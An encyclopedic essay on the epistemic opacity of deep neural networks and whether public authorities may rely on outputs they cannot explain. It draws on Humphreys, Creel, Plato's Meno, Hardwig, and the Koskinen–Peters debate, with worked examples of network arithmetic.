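# Believing Opaque Deep Learning Systems Instead of Understanding Causes in Public Decisions

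## What epistemic opacity is and why deep networks have it

Deep learning is a group of artificial intelligence methods in which a training procedure derives the rules for sorting, scoring or forecasting cases from a large number of examples, instead of programmers writing them. The result is a deep neural network, a function made of many layers of simple calculations whose numerical settings, called parameters, are fitted to the data. These networks label photographs, predict the shapes of proteins and produce the text of chatbots. In *Explaining AI systems, a problem renewed by the success of deep learning*, written for the French data protection authority, Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025) say it is commonplace for administrations to process citizens' data with algorithms.

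Even computer scientists struggle to explain why a deep network produces a particular output from a particular input, according to Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Philosophers call this epistemic opacity, where "epistemic" means "to do with knowledge". It matters especially for public authorities, which must answer for their decisions about people and policies. Some authors hold that governing by outputs nobody can explain takes society backwards, while others hold that a well-tested system deserves reliance whether or not anyone understands it. Both camps mostly agree that deep networks are opaque, but they do not always mean the same thing by it, and the differences are easier to see once we look at a network's arithmetic.

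### How a network computes an output

A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. Boge and Grünke's *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon* describes a common choice, max(0, z), which returns the sum z if it is positive and zero otherwise. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and a network is deep when it has several of them. The weights and biases are the network's parameters.

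A network with two inputs, two hidden units and no biases is small enough to work by hand:

h1 = max(0, x1 − 2·x2)
h2 = max(0, −x1 + 4·x2)
output = 2·h1 − h2

For the input (3, 1), the first unit gives 3 − 2 = 1, the second gives −3 + 4 = 1, and the output is 2 − 1 = 1. Both units are switched on, so the max has no effect and the network reduces to 2·(x1 − 2·x2) − (−x1 + 4·x2) = 3·x1 − 8·x2. If the second input changes to 2, the first sum is 3 − 4 = −1, so h1 is zero. The second sum is −3 + 8 = 5, and the output is −5. With the first unit switched off, the network reduces to a different formula, x1 − 4·x2.

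Two more combinations are possible, which gives four local rules in all:

| Units switched on | Local rule | Example input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | 3·x1 − 8·x2 | (3, 1) | 1 |
| h2 only | x1 − 4·x2 | (3, 2) | −5 |
| h1 only | 2·x1 − 4·x2 | (5, 1) | 6 |
| neither | 0 | (−3, −1) | 0 |

Suppose x1 and x2 are two facts about a person and the output is a score. An extra unit of x1 would add 3 points to the score of a person at (3, 1) but 1 point to the score of a person at (3, 2), although both have the same x1. So even in this example, how much x1 counts depends on which local rule applies.

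With four rules this is no great obstacle, but the number of rules can grow quickly. With two inputs, each hidden unit switches on or off along a straight line in the plane, and each piece of the plane between the lines has its own rule. The k-th line crosses at most k − 1 earlier lines, so it adds at most k pieces, and twenty lines make at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 211 pieces. For one hidden layer of n such units and d inputs, the maximum is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(n, i) for i from 0 to d. With twenty units, going from two inputs to ten raises the maximum from 211 to 616,666, even though the larger network has only 241 parameters.

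These are upper limits, and a trained network may use far fewer rules. But the network is also tiny. The network that made deep learning famous in 2012, by beating all rivals at labelling a collection of photographs called ImageNet, had 60 million parameters, as Berkouk and colleagues recount. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, commonly have hundreds of billions, and some have a trillion or more. Reading out one parameter per second without a break would take nearly two years for the 2012 network and more than 31,000 years for a network with a trillion.

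### How training sets the parameters

In a real network, a training procedure rather than a person sets the weights, which were simply given in the example above. The designers choose the architecture (how many layers and units there are and how they connect) and start with more or less random parameters. The procedure then adjusts these using examples for which the right answer is recorded. A loss function measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. For every parameter, the procedure works out which direction of change would reduce the loss and moves the parameter a little that way. Boge and Grünke write this step as θ′ = θ − ε·g, where θ stands for all the parameters together, g for the gradient of the loss (the direction in which it rises most steeply) and ε for the size of the step. The procedure usually computes g on a small batch of examples at a time. It does this with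 backpropagation, an algorithm that passes the error backwards through the layers using the chain rule of calculus.

One such step on the small network, made to correct one example, also changes the output for another, because all examples share the same parameters. Suppose the right answer for (3, 1) is 3, but the network gives 1. Let the loss be the squared error, let ε be 0.02, and to keep the sums short adjust only the two output weights, now 2 and −1. The error is −2 and both hidden units are at 1, so the gradient for each weight is 2 × (−2) × 1 = −4, and each weight rises by 0.08. The new weights are 2.08 and −0.92, and the output at (3, 1) is 1.16, slightly nearer to 3. The output at (3, 2) also changes, from −5 to −4.6, although that case played no part in the correction.

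Training repeats this step a very large number of times. The developers then test the network on new examples, since a network can fit its training examples closely and still fail on others. The test measures how often the network is right on cases like those in the test. The developers never give the network a statement of what makes an answer right.

### Humphreys' two definitions

The philosopher Paul Humphreys brought the notion of epistemic opacity into the philosophy of science, and he had computer simulations in mind when he did so. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, argued that science done by computer pushes human beings out of the centre of the theory of knowledge, because people must now assess methods that go beyond their own abilities. He gave two definitions, each of which relates a process to a "cognitive agent" X:

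- Epistemic opacity: relative to X at time t, a process is epistemically opaque just in case it has epistemically relevant elements that X does not know at t.
- Essential epistemic opacity: a process is essentially epistemically opaque to X if and only if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of its epistemically relevant elements.

The epistemically relevant elements are roughly those that matter for judging the result, and Humphreys adds that they depend on the kind of process. He gives the example of a mathematical proof, where one reader treats a certain step as part of the justification while another finds it too trivial to state.

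Ordinary opacity depends on what a person knows, so it can go away as they learn more. San Pedro points this out in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, where a process may be opaque to someone on Monday and transparent to the same person on Friday. Essential opacity depends only on the person's capacities, so learning more does not remove it. Humphreys thought that computer simulations are essentially opaque to human beings, since no one can examine and justify every step. The four-rule network is transparent, in his sense, to anyone who has followed the sums above. A network of 60 million parameters is essentially opaque to everyone if every one of its multiplications counts as relevant.

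Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, argues that this proviso is weak because it leads to a dilemma. If the elements are large, such as the state of a simulated climate at a given date, they are plainly relevant, but there are few enough of them for a scientist to know. If they are small, such as single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one matters. Beisbart then considers a repair by the philosophers Durán and Formanek, who call a process opaque when a person cannot check by hand that all the steps of its justification are correct. Their model is the computer proof of the four-colour theorem, in which a machine had to go through more than a thousand configurations. Beisbart finds this definition still too narrow, and proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise.

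Beisbart was writing about simulations, but his definition of opacity suits neural networks better than the repaired definition does. A network's arithmetic is rarely in doubt. A second computer can repeat every multiplication and confirm the result, but this doesn't explain why the network gave a photograph a particular label.

### Open to inspection and still unintelligible

Anyone who has a network's parameters and input can compute its output and print every number in between. In an earlier book, Humphreys had suggested that a computation would become transparent if it were slowed down until a person could examine each step. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel gives several reasons why this would not be enough. Even the simplest program runs faster than anyone can follow, but the programmer can read the log afterwards, so speed is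 not the obstacle. Checking a long program line by line can take more than a lifetime. And tracing one path from input to output doesn't give a person an understanding of the whole system.

Her decisive point is about deep networks. Someone who has the input and the weights can trace how each of thousands of units responds to a new image, and so predict the label. But they still won't know why the network got the image right, how much each unit contributed, or why another network might classify the image differently.

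The local rules show how this is possible. We can read off the exact rule for any single case, as we did with 3·x1 − 8·x2 for (3, 1). But a network of the same type that takes a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so its rule for one photograph is a list of 150,528 weights, one for each colour value of each pixel. That rule holds only for images that switch on the same units. No weight in the list stands for an ear or a tail. A person could memorise the whole list and still be unable to say what the network would do if the animal in the photograph turned its head.

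Berkouk and colleagues contrast deep networks with an older kind of program. To tell cats from giraffes, a programmer who knows that giraffes have long necks writes a rule that returns "giraffe" if the neck takes up more than 30% of the body and "cat" otherwise. In their made-up example, 97% of giraffes and 5% of cats exceed that figure, and the rule is right on 93% of new pictures. Everyone can see what kind of mistake to expect (a giraffe lying down, perhaps). Each quantity in the program means something to its author, and the rule restates knowledge about animals. A trained network is also a sequence of elementary operations, but they do not correspond to its developers' concepts. Creel quotes the sociologist Jenna Burrell, who similarly attributes the opacity of machine learning to a mismatch between optimisation in very many dimensions and the scale on which human beings reason. Researchers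 have methods for recovering some meaning from inside a network, though how well these work is a separate question.

### Secrecy, lack of skill and scale

The opacity discussed so far remains even for experts with full access. In public life, a system is often opaque for a much simpler reason, and the two are easy to confuse. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), surveying the literature in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, list three sources of opacity that Burrell distinguished: a company or a state keeps the system secret, the people looking at it lack the technical skill to read it, or it is too large and complex for anyone to understand. Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* that the best way to make a system transparent depends on the source of its opacity. A court can order a company to disclose its system, and an agency can hire a statistician,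 but neither measure does much about the opacity of a model with a billion weights.

COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, is the standard example of a black box, and it is one because it is proprietary. Doboszewski and Elder, following the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, note that its documentation indicates it is not too complex to understand. Publishing the formula would therefore remove most of the opacity. Much of the public anger about black boxes concerns cases like this one, where a contract keeps the formula secret, and applying it to deep learning requires further argument.

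Burrell's list of three sources is also incomplete. Berkouk and colleagues cite a 2023 report on French administrations that could not explain the results of rule-based programs for calculating allowances. The code was decades old, and programmers had added to it each time the law changed, until the administrations lost track of their own rules. The programs used no neural networks, and secrecy was not the cause.

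Creel sets aside opacity caused by secrecy or lack of skill and examines the opacity that remains for skilled people with full access. She distinguishes three things they might know. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rule by which the system turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, on a particular machine with particular data. Each can be present without the others. Climate models lose functional transparency through "kludges", local fixes that make the program work for no principled reason, and the French allowance programs seem similar. Cosmologists lacked structural transparency when they ran the same model in two standard software packages, compared the results, and found coding errors that their field had not known about.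 For run transparency, Creel mentions balloon-borne telescopes, where cosmic rays flip bits in the hardware, and the risk scores used in criminal courts. If police arrest members of one group more often for the same conduct, a score that relies on past arrests reproduces that bias. Finding it requires knowing how the police records were produced, because neither the algorithm nor the code will show it.

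Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency, so that people can ask for the one that is missing. A deep network can be transparent in structure, since any engineer can say how the layers work, and in its runs, if somebody keeps the logs. It lacks functional transparency because nobody can state the algorithm it has learned. Creel separates the learned algorithm from the one that guides the learning, which is in the textbooks.

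The philosopher Florian Boge draws a similar distinction between opacity about how a network learns and opacity about what it has learned. The lecture slides *Against epistemic transparency in algorithmic science* quote his remark that the "how" kind may involve all three of Creel's forms, so his main addition is the "what" kind. At the Large Hadron Collider, for example, automatic procedures discard all but about 100 of the 600 million collisions that occur each second, and physicists have considered using deep networks for the sorting. According to Creel, some of them object that such a classifier would give little insight into new physics, because it might pick out the interesting collisions very well without physicists knowing which property of the particles it was using. The parallel worry for a public administration is that a network could predict which families will need help while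 nobody knows what it has learned about them, or whether it has learned anything about need.

Anders Søgaard, a computer scientist, asks instead which properties of networks make them opaque. He calls a network inference-opaque when experts cannot say, on inspection, why it generally gives a certain output for a certain input, and training-opaque when they cannot say how its parameters resulted from its training data. These correspond to two ways a doctor may justify a diagnosis: by pointing to a patch on the X-ray, or by saying that earlier patients with these symptoms had the disease. Søgaard then takes models that everybody finds easy to follow, such as a small decision tree (a short series of if-then questions), and adds the suspect properties one at a time. Continuous numbers, hidden variables and bends in the function do not make a small model opaque. People handle such bends without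 trouble in tax brackets. But size alone is enough to make a model inference-opaque, in old-fashioned models as much as in deep networks, since nobody can follow a decision tree with a million branches.

Training-opacity also arises because networks learn in small steps, and the result depends on the order of those steps. In the two-unit network, the correction for (3, 1) left the output weights at 2.08 and −0.92. If the next step is for (3, 2), where the right answer is −5, the network gives −4.6, and the step moves the second weight back to −1.00. The weights then end at 2.08 and −1.00. If the step for (3, 2) comes first, there is no error to correct, and the weights end at 2.08 and −0.92 after the step for (3, 1). When a network learns from millions of examples in random order and no one records that order, no one can reconstruct the history of a single parameter.

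Søgaard correctly shows that bends alone do not make a network opaque, but the verdict on size needs qualifying, because bends are a large part of why size adds so much opacity. Without the max, all the layers of the network with twenty units and ten inputs collapse into a single rule with ten weights and a constant. With a bend in each unit, the network's 241 parameters can yield up to 616,666 rules. A parameter count alone is therefore a poor guide to how hard a model is to follow.

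### Whether opacity lies in the system or in the person

Both of Humphreys' definitions make opacity relative to someone, although Beisbart notes that he sometimes uses the word without saying to whom. A score may be opaque to the caseworker who receives it but transparent to the analyst who built it. On this view, anyone who calls a system opaque needs to say to whom, and anyone who calls it essentially opaque needs to say whose nature makes it opaque to them.

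Accounts in Humphreys' line attribute opacity to some shortcoming in the agent: missing skill, poor practice, or the limits of a human mind. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity, in simulations and in machine learning, neither arises from such limits nor responds to changes in them, and so cannot be explained by them. The lost order of the training examples seems to fit that description, since a cleverer reader of the finished weights is no better placed to recover it if the record no longer exists. For most of what makes networks hard to follow, though, the relative view looks stronger. Size is an obstacle only to a reader who can hold few things in mind at once, and the same 616,666 rules would be no burden to a being with a much larger memory.

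Other writers doubt that opacity is all-or-nothing. San Pedro accepts that it is relative to the agent and infers that it comes in degrees, because two people, or one person at two times, can know more or less about the same process. The agent's nature sets a minimum level of opacity. Boge and Grünke also argue that one kind of opacity is fundamental, but they identify two contingent kinds as well, one that comes with simulations and one that comes with machine learning. These two have different origins, and particle physicists can partly overcome them. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that writers use "opacity" and "transparency" sometimes for properties of AI systems and sometimes for the situation of the people dealing with them, often without making clear which they mean. He argues at more length elsewhere that transparency is a matter of degree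 and depends mainly on what the model is for, and that opacity in the computation does harm only where it hides elements relevant to that purpose. Beisbart (2026), in a chapter on machine learning, allows "opacity" to be either an umbrella term for all these difficulties or the name of one specific problem that explains the rest.

The dispute is partly about words, but it affects what an authority should do. If opacity is relative to persons, the authority can reduce it by training staff or bringing in experts. If opacity is independent of persons, those efforts are wasted, and the authority has to look instead to how the system is built and what records its builders keep. On Greif's view, the authority has to start from its purpose. An auditor can check whether a benefits model errs more often for one group by comparing its outputs with the true outcomes, without seeing the weights, but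 that comparison won't show a claimant which facts led to a refusal.

Humphreys defined opacity for processes, and a public decision is a longer process than the run of a model. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026), a post on an academic blog, applies the notion to offices that adopt large language models. The models replace administrative steps that people could previously inspect, and organisations then redesign the work around them. Asking a chatbot how it works does not solve this, because it has no access to its own machinery either. So an office may become opaque to its own head, even if the model handles only a few of the steps between the application and the decision letter.

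## Believing a result and knowing its causes

An office that acts on outputs it cannot explain may still be right most of the time. Plato asked what is missing when someone is right without knowing why near the end of *Meno*, which the entry *Plato* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates to about 385 BCE. In the dialogue, Socrates and a young aristocrat named Meno discuss how people become good. Socrates imagines two guides on the road to Larissa, a town in northern Greece. One has been there and knows the way, while the other has never made the journey but has a correct opinion about which road to take. Both guides reach the town, so Meno wonders why anyone prizes knowledge more than true opinion if the two serve equally well.

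In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates answers by comparing true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, a legendary sculptor whose figures could walk. An untied statue is worth little because it runs away. Similarly, true opinions do good while they stay, but they soon slip away unless their owner ties them down "with causal reasoning" (W. R. M. Lamb's 1924 translation). Once tied down, they become knowledge and last.

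The Greek word behind "causal" is *aitia*. In *Plato's Epistemology*, Wolfsdorf explains that an *aitia* is whatever is responsible for a thing being as it is, and that a cause in the modern sense is only one kind. Identifying the *aitia* explains why something is so, which is different from having a reason to believe that it is so. When the oracle at Delphi declared Socrates the wisest of the Greeks, he had a good reason to believe it, assuming that the oracle tells the truth. But the declaration baffled him, because he did not think he was wise at all.

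A geometry lesson earlier in the dialogue illustrates the difference. Socrates asks Meno's slave to find a square with twice the area of one whose sides are 2 units long. The slave first tries a side of 4, which gives an area of 16 instead of 8, and then a side of 3, which gives 9. With help he reaches the right answer, a square built on the diagonal of the first. The diagonal cuts the first square into two equal triangles, and the new square contains four of them. Wolfsdorf notes that Socrates does not yet credit the slave with knowledge, because the slave still does not adequately grasp why the answer is true. Someone who had the answer from an oracle could repeat it for this square, but would need to understand the triangles to say what happens with a side of 5 or why the method does not double an oblong.

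Scholars disagree about what tying down a true belief achieves. Schwab's *Explanation in the Epistemology of the Meno* argues that working out the explanation means seeing how a fact rests on the natures of the basic things in its domain. On this reading, justification is the wrong concept for interpreting the dialogue, and the state that Socrates praises is closer to understanding than to what philosophers now call knowledge. Wedgwood's *Plato's Theory of Knowledge* agrees that Plato's knowledge requires some grasp of the explanation, but puts more weight on permanence, meaning that new information could not easily give the knower a good reason to drop the belief. Wedgwood compares a case by the philosopher Gilbert Harman in which someone reads a true report that a political leader has been assassinated and, only by luck, misses the false denials circulating widely. The reader's belief is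 true and justified, but one of those denials could easily have given the reader good reason to drop it.

The disagreement matters for opaque systems. If knowledge is valuable because it lasts, then a long record of success might hold a belief in place as well as an explanation does. A guide who had his directions from a drover with a thousand trips to Larissa behind him would not waver at the first fork. If understanding is what counts, no record can replace it. When a landslide closes the road, the drover's directions are useless, and only someone who knows how the valleys connect can find another way. (Plato's own example fits his answer imperfectly, since the guide who knows the road has merely walked it.)

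Socrates applied the point to government. Athens' most admired statesmen had failed to teach their virtue even to their own sons, and he suggested that they had governed by true opinion, which came to them as a kind of divine gift. He compared them to soothsayers, who say many true things without understanding them.

### Knowing that and knowing why

In *Posterior Analytics*, Aristotle includes knowledge of causes in his definition of scientific knowledge. He writes that we think we know a thing without qualification when we know "the cause on which the fact depends" and know that the fact could not be otherwise. In a later chapter, he distinguishes knowing a fact from knowing the reason why, using the planets as an example. The planets do not twinkle, and things that do not twinkle are near, so the planets are near. The inference is sound if we grant the premises, but it does not explain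 why the planets are near. Their nearness causes them not to twinkle, so making a planet twinkle would not move it further away.

Many predictions have this form. A symptom can be an excellent guide to a disease without being any part of what brings it about.

Both sides of the present debate can quote the opening chapter of Aristotle's *Metaphysics*, which uses medicine to compare experience with art. A person with experience knows that a remedy helped Callias, Socrates and many others with the same illness, while a person with the art of medicine knows what kind of patient it helps and why. Aristotle considered the second person wiser and better able to teach. But he granted that experience is no worse a guide to action than art, and that experienced people often succeed where those with only theory fail, because a doctor treats a particular patient, such as Callias, and not mankind in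 general.

### Belief, knowledge and understanding today

Modern philosophers make finer distinctions among these states. An official at a city's water company might believe that the main under Mill Street will burst this winter. If she is only guessing and the pipe does burst, she had a true belief. If an engineer's report gives her good reason to believe it, her belief is justified, though it may still be false.

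Many philosophers long took knowledge to be justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that this is not enough. Suppose a clerk swapped two files, so that the report the official read is about a different pipe, but the Mill Street main happens to be just as badly corroded. Her belief that the main is corroded is true and she has good reason for it, but she is right by luck. Philosophers still argue over what else knowledge requires to rule out such luck. A common proposal is that the person could not easily have formed a false belief in the same way.

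Understanding requires more than knowing why. The official understands why the main will burst if she grasps that rust has thinned the iron and that cold ground strains it, and can therefore say what would happen if the winter were mild, the pipe were plastic, or the company lowered the pressure. James Woodward, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), made such "what if things had been different" questions the test of an explanation. Stephen Grimm describes understanding as knowledge of causes, where knowing a cause means grasping how one thing depends on another rather than accepting a sentence about it. Alison Hills says understanding involves being able to follow an explanation, give it in one's own words, and draw the right conclusion when the facts are slightly different. An official who has been told that the main will burst because of rust may know why it will burst and still have none of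 these abilities.

So understanding is more than a larger amount of knowledge. A trustworthy witness can pass on knowledge in one sentence, but the listener has to do some of the work of understanding. A person can therefore know something without understanding it, and much of the argument over opaque systems is about which of the two a decision requires.

### The model, the phenomenon and the output

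Suppose the water company trains a deep neural network on records of past bursts, and the network ranks the Mill Street pipe as most at risk. The official can ask whether she understands the network, whether she understands why pipes burst, and whether she has good grounds to believe this output. People who complain that "nobody understands" an AI system often confuse these questions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia, Beisbart similarly separates understanding AI itself from what AI contributes to knowledge and to the understanding of other things.

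Understanding how a model works guarantees neither that its results are reliable nor that its users know the causes of what it predicts. Anyone can follow the sums in the two-unit network without learning anything about the people it scores or whether the scores are right. Even when a rule is both simple and highly reliable, its users may know nothing about causes. For example, eclipses recur after about 6,585 days and 8 hours, so the solar eclipse over Europe in August 1999 had a successor over the United States in August 2017. A person could predict eclipses successfully for a lifetime by adding this interval to past dates, without learning that the moon causes a solar eclipse by passing in front of the sun.

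Someone can have good grounds for believing a model's outputs without understanding the model. The best example is AlphaFold 2, a deep network that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. It did extremely well in a 2020 competition and has since predicted more than 200 million structures. Comparisons with laboratory data indicate that a high fraction of these are very accurate. Beisbart thinks we are justified in believing that its next prediction will be true or nearly so. Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, points out that scientists test few of the predictions directly and take most at face value in further work, such as the search for drugs. Their grounds for believing an untested prediction are therefore that predictions for other proteins have mostly proved accurate when checked.

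Even if the network is well tested, the official needs more than a single accuracy figure to justify believing its predictions. Suppose that 100 of the city's 10,000 pipes will burst, and that the network correctly classifies 95% of the pipes that will burst and 95% of those that won't. It flags 95 pipes that will burst and 495 that won't, so only about 16% of the 590 flagged pipes will burst. The official can calculate this without understanding how the network works, and understanding its layers would not make up for skipping the calculation.

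An opaque model also doesn't prevent people from understanding the phenomenon by other means. The company's engineers understood corrosion before they had the network. A model's output may also help explain something else. For example, a predicted protein shape can help a biologist explain why a drug binds to the protein, although it doesn't explain why the protein folds into that shape. A model's opacity prevents people from understanding the phenomenon only when the model is their sole source of insight. The physicists had this worry about using a deep network to pick out interesting particle collisions.

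Opacity does, however, make good grounds for a belief easier to lose. The philosopher Koskinen describes an experiment by Tom Brown and colleagues, who designed a small, brightly coloured patch that anyone can print and place in a scene. Image classifiers then label the picture "toaster", regardless of the lighting, the camera angle or what else is in it. It is not entirely clear why the patch works. Before the experiment, a user with good test results had good grounds for believing the labels. Afterwards, the same user has to wonder what else might cause such an error, and cannot list the possibilities in a principled way without understanding how the classifier works. That understanding would have made the user's belief more stable, which is roughly what Socrates wanted understanding to do.

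Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) argue in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* that relying on opaque AI undermines doctors' knowledge when the stakes are high. This is plausible if high stakes require doctors to rule out more possible errors, but less plausible as a general rule, because further tests can rule out many errors without anyone examining how the model works internally.

### Certainty without a reason in mathematics

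Mathematics offers the clearest example of knowing that something is true without knowing why. In 2026 AI systems produced many new proofs, some of them in formal languages such as Lean. An ordinary computer program can check that each line of a formal proof follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. If the proof passes, the theorem is true, provided that the formal statement expresses what mathematicians meant. A mathematician can then be certain of the theorem without knowing what idea makes it true or whether it would still hold under a weaker assumption.

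*In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (Schliesser, 2026) discusses the mathematician Terence Tao's remarks on AI proofs. Tao values the slow route to a result, including the dead ends, and AI delivers the answer without it. Schliesser adds that people who took the slow route also learned about their tools and about how different fields relate. He infers that answers are fragile when they come without steps that people can survey, because somebody very skilled still has to check them, and that machines built to do the checking would also be opaque.

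This last step seems too quick for formal proofs. The checker is far smaller than the network that found the proof, and people can read it, so the network's opacity does not carry over to the verdict. Mathematicians do lose understanding, and Tao's point about the journey stands. But few public decisions resemble a theorem. No program can check line by line that a forecast about a water main or a family is true.

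### Hardwig on depending on experts

People generally understand little of what they believe, which is a problem for anyone who demands understanding before belief. Hardwig (1985) begins *Epistemic Dependence* with a list of things he believes without possessing the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his irregular heartbeat is a premature contraction. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but life is too short to do so for all of them. Some of the evidence would also be beyond him. He had struggled with freshman calculus and doubted that he could ever follow the case for relativity.

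Hardwig argues that such beliefs are still rational. If an expert, A, has good reasons to believe a proposition p, and a layman, B, has good reasons to believe that A has them, then B has good reason to believe p. This holds even if B could not carry out the inquiry, judge its merits or understand how the evidence supports the conclusion. Hardwig argues that denying this means accepting that the more a culture knows, the less rational its members' beliefs become, and he concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself.

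Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig reproduces the first page of a physics article with 99 authors, which reported how often a beam of light produced certain short-lived particles. The team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and another 50 on collecting data. They looked through more than two million pictures and measured some 300,000 events to isolate 47 that mattered. Many of the authors would not know how a given number in the article was reached, and none had all the evidence. In Hardwig's view, either a person can know something "vicariously", without the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it, or only the community knows it. Zakharova takes a view like the second about AlphaFold, arguing that its predictions can count as scientific knowledge held by a community.

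Hardwig holds that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence for the claim. On his account, an official who believes a well-tested network without understanding it seems no worse off than a patient who believes a cardiologist. But the network is not a person, and there may be no person who has the evidence for a single output in the way a cardiologist has the evidence for a diagnosis.

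One way round this is to reject the thesis that people who defer to experts have no evidence. Almassi does so in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, while keeping Hardwig's view of how much experts depend on one another. That seems right, because an expert's word makes a proposition more probable, which is what evidence does. By the same reasoning, the output of a tested network is evidence too. The flag on Mill Street raised the probability of a burst from 1% to 16%. But a patient can do things with a cardiologist that the official cannot do with the network, and the most developed reply to the comparison starts from that difference.

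### Koskinen on the chain of trust

A cardiologist can give reasons, other cardiologists can examine them, and people can blame her if she was careless. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) centres an argument about research on this accountability. Philosophers who follow Hardwig hold that scientists must trust one another, not just rely on one another. Trust can be betrayed, as when a colleague fakes data, whereas a rope that breaks only disappoints us. Scientists also make choices that involve values, such as which kind of error is worse, and their colleagues have to trust that these choices were acceptable. Peer review, training and record-keeping keep such trust rational.

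Most researchers cannot explain their own instruments, but they trust someone who can. Koskinen argues that essentially opaque AI breaks this arrangement. Nobody fully understands how the system works, so researchers have no one to trust who can take full, informed responsibility for it. She calls the system a "quasi-agent" because scientists depend on it as they previously depended only on people, but it cannot take responsibility for anything. Durán and Formanek base reliance on thorough testing. Koskinen agrees that their account describes current practice well, but objects that it leaves out responsibility.

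One proposal is to count the scientist and the system together as one agent, with the scientist responsible for both. Koskinen examines a version by Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard, who require the scientist to be in a position to notice when something goes wrong. A scientist will notice if the classifier calls a seagull a toaster, but not if it makes an equally serious mistake that is less obvious. Andy Clark drops the requirement because people don't monitor their own memories either. Koskinen replies that in science they do, since historians don't accept recollections as evidence without question.

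An obvious objection is that human minds are opaque too. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, describes the wider dispute as one about double standards, over whether AI must be more transparent than human reasoners. Koskinen answers that a scientist's justification is public and need not retrace the thoughts that led to the claim. A chemist may get an idea in a dream, as long as the experiment that supports it is open to all. She accepts that people base some ordinary decisions on opaque human judgment, so her argument doesn't automatically apply to every public decision. It applies best where an authority has to give reasons that others can examine.

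### Whether the chain really breaks

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, thinks that Koskinen sets too strict a condition for responsibility. Parents are responsible for damage done by their three-year-old without fully understanding the child's brain, which is more complex than any existing AI. Developers can design, monitor and control a system so that it is reliable and follows accepted procedures, and this is enough to make them responsible for it. If responsibility required full understanding, Peters adds, developers could escape blame by pointing to the opacity of their own product.

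Koskinen replied in 2024 that developers can be morally and sometimes legally responsible for building a tool without being able to take informed responsibility for its results. She wrote that trusting a researcher who classifies data requires that someone can explain, on request, the criteria for individual classifications. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters objects that human classifiers cannot guarantee this either, since irrelevant features may influence them without their noticing. He would treat trust as a matter of degree.

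Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, uses AlphaFold 2 as a counterexample to Koskinen. He argues that relying on an opaque system requires the system to be reliable, but does not require trust in someone who understands everything the network has learned. Researchers must have compellingly established that reliability for the context in question, and the people who ran the tests must deserve trust. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, by contrast, considers the principles that entitle scientists to rely on deep learning to be philosophically new. On either view, there is still a chain of accountable people, and it ends with those who tested the system rather than with someone who understands it.

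Peters and Ortmann are more convincing about responsibility in general. Hardwig's 99 physicists vouched for a result that none of them could have explained in full, and much human science would fail a standard of "full grasp". But Koskinen's demand concerning individual classifications is harder to dismiss, as Peters's own example shows. He describes a neuroradiologist who supports a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease by citing plaques in a region of the brain, her training on thousands of scans, and her record of accuracy. Her training and record are evidence that her method is reliable, and a tested network can have both, but the plaques are evidence about this patient. A second radiologist can look at them and disagree, and the first can say what she would have concluded if they had been absent.

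A network needs a post hoc explanation to offer anything comparable, meaning that a second method explains the output afterwards. Peters believes these explanations can be adequate if developers check them in several ways, for example by masking the features an explanation highlights and seeing whether performance drops. He concedes that current methods may still need much improvement.

Sometimes the missing reason does little harm because people can find one for themselves. Koskinen agrees with Duede that an opaque system is unproblematic as a source of hypotheses if the justification comes from elsewhere. The water company can treat the flag on Mill Street as a tip, send an engineer to dig, and repair the pipe because of the rust she finds. Officials do not have this option when a network forecasts that a family will be in difficulty two years from now. They can inspect the family's present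 circumstances but not the predicted event, so if they act at once, they must rely partly on the network's record.

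## The argument that deciding by opaque systems is a social regression

An authority that intervenes because a network forecasts trouble for a family asks that family to accept a judgment whose grounds nobody can state. Some authors hold that a society whose offices do this routinely is giving up something it took centuries to gain. In outline, their argument is:

1. Modern public authority rests on reasons that others can test.
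2. Opaque systems give results without such reasons.
3. Officials who act on those results put trust in place of testing.
4. So authority returns to an older form, in which people accept a decision because of where it comes from.

The argument depends largely on what "test" means. Suppose a tax office tells a man that he owes €400 because he left out the rent from a flat. He can test this reason by showing that he had already sold the flat. If the office tells him only that a network gave his tax return a score of 0.83, he has nothing to rebut, even if 83 of every 100 returns with that score contain an error. Somebody may well have tested the network by comparing its scores with audit results, which would establish its reliability but would not give the man a reason for his bill. Supporters of the argument regard testing reasons as the mark of modern authority, while their opponents think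 testing for reliability can be enough.

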